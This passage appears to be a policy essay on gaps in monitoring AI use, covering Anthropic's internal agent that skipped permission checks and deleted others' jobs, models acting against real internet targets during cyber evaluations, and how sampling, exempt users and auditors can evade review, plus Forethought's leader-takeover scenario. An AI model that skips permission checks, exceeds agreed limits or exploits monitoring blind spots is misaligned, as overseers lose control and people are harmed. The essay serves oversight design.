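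Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record that could confirm this. A later reviewer could see the damage but would have little evidence of how the agent came to cause it. In the coverage test, all of this employee's use would count as unreviewed, no matter how thoroughly Anthropic checked everyone else on the cluster. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the permission checks.

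In its April alignment update, the company said it hoped to improve the coverage of internal monitoring. Its August report, as quoted by thezvi, said the monitoring still did not cover all employees or all use of clusters with very sensitive resources. The company's published sampling rates applied to "most internal users", and it excluded some non-coding use, though it logged most of that. The number and roles of the remaining users are not public. The incident shows a gap in coverage on a sensitive system, but it does not show that the unmonitored employee was poorly supervised, because they may have worked closely with colleagues or almost alone.

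The eleven-month fault in Anthropic's biological-weapons filters affected a much larger group: contractors who converse with models and rate their answers on its human feedback platforms. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges, an average of about 2,660 each. The Next Web reports that most could hold open-ended conversations. Vendors vetted these workers, but Anthropic says many vendors could not have screened out even people seeking to make known types of chemical or biological weapons.

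Anthropic kept the transcripts, but the system did not record the filters' flags, so even a dangerous request could not lead to a review. Counting retained transcripts would have made coverage look good. The problem would have shown up in the number of reviews the filters triggered, which was zero for eleven months. An unexpected zero in one group is a reason to test the monitor before concluding that the group behaves well.

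Anthropic's risk report in February did not treat the feedback platforms as a source of risk. The later review found no clearly worrying misuse, but Anthropic said the discovery raised the likelihood that it had similar problems it did not know about. Listing everyone with access and checking when reviewers last read a record from each person might have exposed the missing group sooner.

In April 2026, an outside tip also revealed that a few contractors had obtained a key to models beyond their assigned work. They had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, which suggests that the delay was in detection. The Next Web reports that nobody took model weights or reached customer data. This is better evidence about contractors than the filter fault alone, because some of them did misuse their access. However, a few cases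 among tens of thousands of people are almost no evidence of how common misuse was.

### The evaluations sampled at a low rate

The blog post about the August report also claims that all the cyber incidents behind Anthropic's higher risk rating occurred in traffic sampled at 0.2%. This may be wrong, because Anthropic says the three incidents it reported on 30 July happened inside a third party's evaluation environment, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, reported a separate incident from its own testing. The claim could still be right if Anthropic counted outside evaluators' requests as part of the internal traffic it sampled at that rate, but Anthropic's post does not say so.

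Sampling at such a rate could easily have missed the actions in the AISI case. According to the blog post, the institute ran one challenge 122 times in late July with several models. In ten runs, models acted against real targets on the internet, and 17 of the 19 actions came from Claude Mythos 5. If each of those 17 had left one record in traffic sampled at 0.2%, the chance of sampling at least one would have been about 3%. Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts when it published its risk report.

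Anthropic is clearer about the wider gap in its monitoring, which had focused on internal coding agents and missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. It monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but for most it only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. Many evaluators work with reduced safeguards so they can find out what a model can do. The incidents show that Anthropic checked unusually dangerous use less than some ordinary coding. They concerned the models' behaviour, so they are not evidence that the evaluators did anything wrong.

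At the end of August, Anthropic announced that it was extending offline monitoring to most other internal use of frontier agents and had begun building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. A new classifier in its evaluation environments blocks an action before it runs and alerts a person if the model tries to escape or unexpectedly gains internet access. The company also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to monitor each run continuously and end any run that exceeds its agreed limits.

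These changes cover some of the people the earlier checks missed. Anthropic has not published review rates by group of users, so outsiders can't tell whether the people still missed are mainly those with the least supervision. A follow-up test could list everyone who lacked logging or monitoring in July and count how many had both by the end of the year.

Anthropic's general argument about coverage also works less well for people than for models. *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic* (2026), a blog post explaining the report's reasoning, summarises the argument in four steps. A model with harmful goals would probably make several attempts, many attempts would be where monitors operate, the monitors would detect at least one, and the company could then prevent further harm.

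Suppose monitoring covers 90% of use and a model makes 20 harmful attempts spread at random across all use. The chance that all 20 fall in the unmonitored part is practically zero. But an employee who works entirely in the unmonitored 10% could make any number of improper requests without one reaching a monitor. One person's work usually isn't spread across the organisation, so high average coverage can be reassuring about a widely used model but doesn't show whether a particular user is monitored.

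### Two government leaks

The CIA found a similar division between its ordinary systems and its most sensitive ones. In 2016, an employee stole a large collection of hacking tools from its Center for Cyber Intelligence, the unit that develops them. The agency did not realise this until WikiLeaks announced the material in March 2017. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) found that the system holding the stolen data did not monitor user activity and had no robust way to audit its servers. Staff shared administrator passwords, and the unit had no effective controls on removable storage.

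Because of the missing records, the task force could estimate only that the employee had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. It also warned that if a hostile state had received the data and kept it secret, the CIA might still not have known about the loss.

According to the report, the CIA secured its main office network early but let specialist units build and run their own systems outside the control of its central IT staff, for the sake of speed and function. As a result, the hacking tools were on a system that was monitored less closely than much of the agency's routine work. This supports the idea that isolated teams get fewer checks, though the report gives no review rates and the unit's poor security had several causes.

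Jack Teixeira's case was different because useful records did exist. Teixeira, an airman who maintained computer networks in an intelligence unit of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted classified documents online until his arrest in April 2023. Once investigators had a reason to look, they could trace his activity. An FBI affidavit from the same month cited government logs showing that he had viewed one of the leaked documents and had searched classified reporting for the word "leak".

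The Air Force inspector general's report, released in December 2023, described weak supervision on the night shift. Staff on that shift sometimes worked alone for hours, and the unit had no controls to monitor what they printed. But colleagues and supervisors had seen some of Teixeira's behaviour. People in his chain of command knew of as many as four questionable incidents, and several failed to report what they knew to security officials. The inspector general concluded that earlier reports could have shortened the leak by months.

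The CIA unit's system lacked the records to sample, so a larger sample would not have helped. In Teixeira's unit, a timely review of existing records might have led someone to ask why a network technician was reading so much intelligence. His case also shows a limit of the ranking test. Counting how often others see someone's work gives too high a score if they neither question it nor pass on what they see. To detect this, an organisation could check how often colleagues' concerns reach the people who can investigate them.

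### When powerful users get more checks

Some rules instead require more monitoring of people with unusual access. *SP 800-53*, the catalogue of security controls from the US standards agency NIST, includes additional monitoring of privileged users, such as system administrators, whose accounts can do things that ordinary accounts can't. NIST selects this control for high-impact systems. The full review of the FBI's US-person queries since 2024 similarly gives sensitive searches more scrutiny than the rest.

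AI companies have adopted similar controls for model weights. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy page (Anthropic, 2023) includes security plans from October 2024. Under these plans, employees would get only temporary access to weights, with the fewest possible permissions, and would need to give a justification and get another employee's approval. Staff would monitor access both manually and with automated detection. The plans were non-binding, and some of the controls were already in place.

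Later evidence suggests that Anthropic has put at least part of this into practice. The August risk report lists two-person approval for access to weights, hourly reauthentication for privileged cloud accounts and central monitoring for unusual activity, according to the blog post about it. Anthropic also says that the security drive it began in April reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to weights or customer data. These measures tighten checks on people with more power, although Anthropic redacted caveats about six of the ten controls on the list.

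Controls on weights mostly show who opened a file or entered a system. They may reveal nothing about what someone with legitimate access asks a helpful-only model to do. Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard also doesn't protect against all insiders. It used to exclude only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but in May 2025 Anthropic widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state.

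A monitoring rule also helps only if it is applied to the system in question. The US government's 2012 minimum standards for insider-threat programmes called for agencies to monitor user activity on classified networks, but the theft at the CIA four years later happened on a system without such monitoring. An auditor should therefore count both reviews and logged use, even where the rules require extra attention to sensitive work.

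The contrary examples may partly fit the suspicion that less-supervised people get fewer checks. An administrator's privileges appear on an access list, so a security team can find and monitor her more closely. No such list identifies a contractor whose two employers each rely on the other to supervise him, or a technician who works alone at night. Extra monitoring based on privilege will miss such people unless they also have unusual permissions. In the coverage test, an organisation could split each supervision group by access level to see whether powerful users get enough extra review to make up for having fewer colleagues around.

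### Why incidents can't settle the question

Leaks and accidents that become public are a selected sample. Suppose 100 people misuse a system, 95 of them in closely checked groups and five in groups with no checks. If reviews stop 98% of the 95 checked cases early, about two become public scandals. If all five unchecked cases also become scandals, roughly 70% of the scandals come from groups with 5% of the misuse. A reader of the news might conclude that unchecked staff misbehave far more often, although this example assumes no such difference.

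Selection can also make the problem look smaller. Misuse that leaves no record and causes no visible damage may never be discovered, as the CIA task force recognised. The incident with the Anthropic employee's agent became known because the agent deleted jobs. If it had copied a file under the same conditions, it might have gone unnoticed. Companies that disclose their failures in detail will also seem worse than those that publish nothing.

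A direct test would measure how closely each user is supervised, then compare review rates across all users, including those with no known misconduct. None of the published figures discussed so far do this. Anthropic gives rates by type of traffic, and OpenAI says which deployments its monitor covers, but neither breaks down its reviews by how closely others supervise the users. The FBI's older schedule comes closer, since the Justice Department visited small offices less often than large ones, but a small office may still have attentive managers. The later full review of US-person queries also removed the difference between small and large offices for the queries it covers.

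The evidence supports the claim that sensitive work can go without ordinary checks for a long time, particularly when it uses separate systems or outside workers, and that nobody may notice until something visible goes wrong. It is not yet proven that this happens more often to poorly supervised people.

GovAI recommends that AI companies publish the share of model outputs they monitor for each type of deployment. If companies also broke this share down by how closely users are supervised, and counted unlogged use, outsiders could test, without waiting for another incident, whether the least supervised users are checked least. Companies could combine the smallest groups to protect individuals and give regulators the more detailed figures confidentially.

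## Auditing executives, administrators and the auditors themselves

A company that runs the coverage test may find that reviewers almost never read its executives' queries. Raising the sampling rate may not fix this, because some users have power over the audit as well as the AI system. An administrator who runs the log storage may be able to delete a record before anyone samples it. A chief executive can exempt her account from logging, or tell the audit team not to review a project. Auditors can open everyone else's records, and nobody checks what they do with them unless the company arranges it.

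Suppose a chief executive asks an internal model to search staff messages for people who opposed her in a board dispute. The reviewer who samples this record works for a manager who reports to her. He can probably see that the request is improper, but he may fear for his job if he writes that down. If reviewers read 25% of her records, recognise 80% of the improper ones and dare to report a tenth of those, each improper record has a 2% chance of leading to a finding. Reading all her records would raise that chance to 8%, while keeping the 25% sample but always reporting the improper ones they recognised would raise it to 20%.

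### Forethought's case for watching leaders

Forethought considers the leaders of AI projects among the people most likely to use AI to seize power, along with heads of state and military officials. Anyone who wants to take over a country today needs soldiers, officials and other staff to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. AI systems that could replace those people and obey one person would remove the need for their cooperation.

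Forethought expects fewer people to have access to the strongest models as those models become more dangerous. Even if a company restricts them to a few employees, its chief executive could demand access without limits or monitoring, perhaps by arguing that this would make her more productive or reduce the company's legal liability, and employees would find it hard to refuse. If AI later replaces the researchers who now need these models for their work, only a few leaders may still have access. They could then use the models to plan a takeover, break into military systems or build secret loyalties into the next generation of models.

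Forethought wants companies to log all internal use and review it for attempts to tamper with models or security. A single session of misuse may look like ordinary lobbying or security research, so reviewers should examine patterns across many sessions and know each user's role. Staff should use models that lack guardrails only through an interface that logs their use, or with several people's permission. A test team should try to defeat these protections under realistic conditions. Forethought insists that the protections hold against even the most senior executives, and that trusted outsiders learn who uses the systems, for what, and with how much computing power.

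The scenario is speculative, and Forethought acknowledges in its April 2025 report that it depends on AI far more capable than any that existed then. Such AI may not arrive soon, and a chief executive who had it might not be able to overcome a state. No such coup has happened, so nobody can estimate the risk from past cases. A determined leader might also remove the safeguards first. Forethought replies that a leader couldn't remove some of them alone, such as terms in a government contract, and that many people would try to seize power only if an easy opportunity arose.

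A company doesn't have to settle this dispute before it decides to audit its leaders. Checks on the use of ordinary databases have already failed when the people running them looked after their own interests or misused their own access. These cases provide little evidence of how likely a coup is, but the same weaknesses would be more dangerous with stronger AI.

### Abuses that needed no advanced AI

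In November 2014, news reports described "God View", an internal Uber tool that displayed riders' personal information. They also said an executive had suggested hiring people to look into the private lives of journalists who criticised the company. Uber responded publicly that data security specialists closely monitored and audited access to rider and driver accounts "on an ongoing basis". The US Federal Trade Commission's complaint *In the Matter of Uber Technologies, Inc* (2018) alleges that this claim was false or misleading.

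Uber built an automated monitor that December but, according to the complaint, did not design or staff it to keep up with thousands of workers. It stopped using the monitor in about August 2015 and began to develop another. For roughly the next six months, Uber monitored access only to the accounts of certain "internal high-profile users", such as Uber executives, and checked access to anyone else's data only if an employee reported a colleague. Until May 2016, it also failed to follow up promptly on automated alerts. In its public statement, the FTC said Uber had rarely monitored internal access to users' and drivers' data during this period, which lasted more than nine months.

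When Uber cut back its monitoring, it continued to protect its executives' data, but riders lost that protection. The executives may therefore have had less reason to notice the gap. The complaint doesn't state whether anyone checked the executives' own searches, so it isn't evidence that they escaped review.

Another reason Uber's administrators were hard to audit is that, until about September 2014, all its programs and engineers used a single key to a major data store. That key gave full administrative control over everything in the store. A log of the key's use could not, by itself, have shown which engineer opened a file.

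Members of the internal audit team at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owned TikTok, misused data while looking for the source of leaks to the press. They obtained data from journalists' TikTok accounts, including IP addresses, to find out whether the journalists had been in contact with employees. *TikTok's latest data privacy blunder will 'significantly' undermine public trust* (Wagner, 2022) quotes a December 2022 memo in which TikTok's chief executive, Shou Chew, told staff that the people involved had "misused their authority".

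TikTok's *Responses to Additional Questions for the Record* (2023), written answers to a US congressional committee, give a fuller account. Lawyers oversaw an authorised leak inquiry that covered internal documents and messages. According to TikTok, some of the auditors then went beyond this inquiry without telling the lawyers. Between July and October 2022, they compared a US journalist's IP addresses with those of employees, and in September they used some of the same techniques on a journalist in Britain.

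TikTok already had an approval process for user data, which took account of how sensitive the data was and whether the requester needed it. The auditors got approval because they "did not fully disclose the reasons" for their requests. After an article in Forbes that October, ByteDance hired an outside law firm, which discovered the access. Three of the four employees involved lost their jobs and the fourth resigned. TikTok said the investigation, still under way, had found no evidence that executives knew beforehand, but this was the company's own account of its conduct.

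*TikTok team accused of spying had a history of employee complaints* (Matsakis, 2023) reports former employees' claims that ByteDance's leaders let the team investigate staff by almost any means, with little apparent oversight. One man in Berlin provided documents showing that neither his manager nor his human resources representative knew he was under investigation. Secrecy can stop a suspect from destroying evidence, but it also means fewer people can question what the investigators do.

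OpenAI may have a more powerful tool for finding leakers. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* relays a 2026 report by The Information based on one unnamed source. According to that source, OpenAI's security team gives a special version of ChatGPT the text of a news article about the company. The system searches internal documents and employees' Slack messages and email for files or channels that contain the published information, then lists who had access to them. It is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way.

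A company may have good reason to investigate a leak, so the report, even if accurate, doesn't describe an abuse. But the same search could expose an employee who had contacted a regulator, and it could easily cast suspicion on innocent people. If 300 people could open a leaked document and one of them sent it to a journalist, a list of everyone with access would include 299 people who didn't. The query log should therefore record the security team's use of such a tool, along with the leak inquiry that justified each search.

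### A log and a draw that leaders can't control

A log fingerprint held outside the company can reveal that an administrator changed an old record, but it can't restore the original text. The company needs a full copy of the log for that, in storage that the log's administrators can't open. Each record should reach the copy within seconds, or an administrator could change it first. The company could encrypt the copy and split the key between a security officer and a board member, so that neither could read it alone.

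A chief executive who can order both sets of administrators to delete a record can defeat this without technical skill. The company could keep the copy with an outside provider, under a contract that requires a director's signature before anyone shortens the retention period or closes the account. She could still arrange for a new tool to bypass the log, so the people who compare the log with billing and compute records should not report to her either.

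Someone outside the executives' reporting line should also choose the records. This could be a board member or an outside auditor, and the order of the steps matters:

1. The company fixes the log for the quarter and sends the selector its fingerprint and the number of records in each stratum.
2. The selector draws record numbers at random and sends them to the reviewers.
3. The reviewers open those records in the outside copy, after checking that the copy still matches the fingerprint.

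If the company learned which records would be sampled before it finalized the log, it could replace an embarrassing record with a harmless one. Auditors also need to sample executives' queries as a separate stratum. If 12 executives make 3,000 queries in a quarter, a 0.2% sample would contain about six of those queries. A minimum of ten from each executive would give 120, which would take four hours to read at two minutes each.

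Even a random sample of an executive's queries will miss those she asks other people to run. If she tells an assistant or an engineer to run a query, the log will show only that person's name. The purpose record should therefore include who requested the work. Reviewers can then sample the queries whose records name her along with her own, and ask the employees involved what she told them. A spoken instruction may leave no record, so this check depends on employees feeling safe enough to answer honestly.

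### Exemptions and the auditors' own searches

An exemption from logging or review should need approval from two people, neither of whom reports to the person who wants it. For the chief executive, at least one of them would have to be a board member. If each approver has a 30% chance of refusing an improper request and they decide independently, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.7², or 51%. The second approval adds no protection if both approvers do whatever the chief executive wants.

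The ByteDance case also suggests that two approvers may both approve a request in good faith if they read the same incomplete reason. They should see supporting records, such as the scope of an authorised inquiry, and someone should later compare what the user did with what she said she would do. Nobody can make that comparison if an exemption stops all logging, so it is better to limit who may read the logs than to stop creating them.

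Auditors' own searches are easier to judge than most because they should have a list of assigned records and open cases. Software can compare every record they open with that list and send mismatches to a reviewer on another team. At ByteDance, this check could have flagged a search for a journalist's IP address, but only if the leak inquiry had been limited in writing to internal documents and messages and the investigators had been unable to change those limits.

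A second team also needs to sample the searches that match a case, since an investigator can open an improper case and then search only within it. Someone has to check the second team too, but the work shrinks quickly at each stage. If auditors open 4,000 records in a quarter and the second team checks 5% of them, it examines 200. A director could then check 5% of the second team's work by reading ten. She could still miss a breach, or she might be one of the people who want it hidden, so an outside auditor should take her place from time to time.

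### A route to the board

Auditors need to be able to send a finding about an executive to the board without showing it to that executive first. They should also report exemptions and review rates separately for executives, administrators and auditors, because a company-wide average would hide differences between these groups. Reporting to the board is less useful if the chief executive chairs it or chose most of its members. Directors may also lack the technical knowledge to question a plausible excuse, and a board that meets four times a year may be slow to act on an urgent finding.

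A company can test whether its reviewers report executives as readily as other staff. With a director's permission, someone could plant 20 improper records in the reviewers' sample, ten under engineers' names and ten under executives' names, with similar requests in both groups. If the reviewers report nine of the engineers' records and two of the executives', they probably can recognise a breach but are afraid to report one by an executive. The company would have to tell the named people afterwards and keep the planted records out of its published breach rate. It would also have to keep the test secret from the reviewers, who might report executives more readily than usual if they knew about it.

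### An internal audit function

*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) proposes a permanent team to check whether a company's risk management works. In corporate governance, "internal audit" means a team that is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board, usually through its audit committee. This is narrower than the everyday meaning, which covers any audit a company does of itself.

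Schuett bases the proposal on the Three Lines Model, a common way to divide responsibility for risk, especially in finance. The last column applies it to a query-log audit.

| Line | Role in the model | In a query-log audit |
|---|---|---|
| First | Provides products and services, and has ultimate responsibility for managing risk | Teams that use the models, and their managers |
| Second | Provides expertise and support, and monitors and challenges the first line | Security staff and the central team that reads sampled records |
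| Third | Gives the board independent assurance and advice | Internal auditors who test whether the other teams' checks work |

Under this arrangement, internal auditors would check whether the log is complete, repeat some of the central team's reviews and check what happened to its findings. They wouldn't normally read staff queries to look for misuse, because if they also ran the main review, they would have to assure the board about the quality of their own work. ByteDance's department carried out investigations as well as audits, so it might have had to judge controls that its own investigators wanted to get around.

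After the scandal, ByteDance said it would split the department. According to Matsakis, the investigators would report to the legal department and the internal auditors to the chief financial officer. A new oversight council would supervise investigations. The split should make it easier for one team to check the other, and lawyers might have stopped the searches for journalists' data if they had known about them. But a team that answers only to the chief financial officer is not independent of senior management in Schuett's sense. The head of internal audit also needs to be able to report directly to the board, and the board should appoint that person and set their pay.

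The audit office also needs a secure place in the organisation. The FBI's reorganisation of its Office of Internal Auditing shows that managers can alter an audit office without changing any records. An AI company could require a board vote before anyone cuts the auditors' budget, restricts their access or moves them to a new department.

Schuett suggests that internal auditors could also receive whistleblowers' reports. This could help an employee whose manager told her to run an improper query, provided she believes the auditors won't pass her name to management. She would have good reason to doubt that if the company used the same team to find leakers.

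Schuett cites studies that associate internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention. The studies cover companies in general, and well-run companies may be more likely to have both good auditors and little fraud, so the studies don't show how much internal audit would help an AI developer. He also warns that internal audit slows work down, that senior management can capture it, and that its value depends on how well individual auditors spot bad practices. An AI company would need auditors who understand agents and model access as well as financial controls.

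### What outsiders may see

Outside auditors depend less on a company's executives than its own staff do, although the company may still pay them and decide what they can see. Anthropic has committed to embedding independent evaluators, with deeper access to its models and "internal information" than outside evaluators usually get. By 15 December 2026 it plans to publish a proposal on how governments can support such access, including how to fund the evaluators and protect their independence. Its roadmap doesn't specify whether internal information includes staff query logs, so an evaluator could study a model closely without seeing what the chief executive asked it.

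Six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord in September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported that month in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. A general commitment to audit internal controls leaves open whether the auditor may read individual queries. An auditor could approve a company's written procedure for reviewing executives without sampling any of the executives' records.

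If a company's safety plan promised sampled reviews of executives' queries, the outside auditors that Illinois's law requires from 2028 would have a clear reason to ask for evidence that the reviews took place. But a summary from the company might count as evidence, and the duty to check a plan does not by itself give auditors a right to read the log.

None of the three arrangements clearly gives an outsider access to staff query logs. The Justice Department's audit of the FBI shows that such access can work. An outsider auditing an AI company would similarly need the right to choose records, interview users and report serious findings without the company's permission.

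Governments may need a different arrangement when their own leaders use AI. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* notes that government contracts often require AI companies to retain no data, so the supplier may have no log to review. It proposes that the US government comprehensively log its use of AI and treat the logs as federal records. Software would report suspicious AI behaviour to an oversight body, such as a congressional committee or a court like the one that supervises surveillance. The official who gave the AI its orders would then not control the findings, although she might still influence which systems keep a log.

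### Confidential and privileged queries

Executives have some good reasons to object to these reviews. They may ask a model about a merger, planned job losses or a colleague's illness, and a reviewer who learned of an unannounced deal could trade on it. Like other staff who fear the audit, they may move difficult work out of the logged system.

In the US, attorney-client privilege also makes it risky for a company to give every outside auditor its whole log. Privilege lets a client keep confidential communications with a lawyer out of court when their purpose is to obtain legal advice. If the company shows a privileged record to an outsider, it may lose that protection, and an opponent in a lawsuit could then demand the record. But privilege doesn't cover everything an executive labels as legal, and a query doesn't become privileged just because a lawyer later receives a copy.

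Sealed review is one way to audit executives' confidential or privileged queries. When an executive marks a query as confidential or privileged, the system stores it in full but hides the text from ordinary reviewers. They can still see who made the query, when, with which model and what actions followed. If an agent switched off a monitor or copied model weights, they can investigate that action without reading any legal advice. A cleared lawyer who doesn't report to the executive reads a random sample of the sealed text. The lawyer tells the audit team only whether each use was proper and whether the label was justified, unless a serious breach requires revealing more.

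Suppose executives seal 300 of their 3,000 queries in a quarter and the lawyer reads 30 of the sealed queries. If 12 of those had no good reason to be sealed, the estimate for all 300 is 120, and the company should tighten the rule or ask for a reason with each label. The audit team should also report how many queries each executive seals, since a sudden rise may mean the executive is using the label to avoid review.

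The lawyer still has to be someone the executives can't easily influence. A director could appoint her for a fixed term, and the company's own counsel could argue to her that a record should stay sealed. If the company and an outside auditor disagree about privilege, a judge or another neutral lawyer could inspect the record privately, although that takes time and money.
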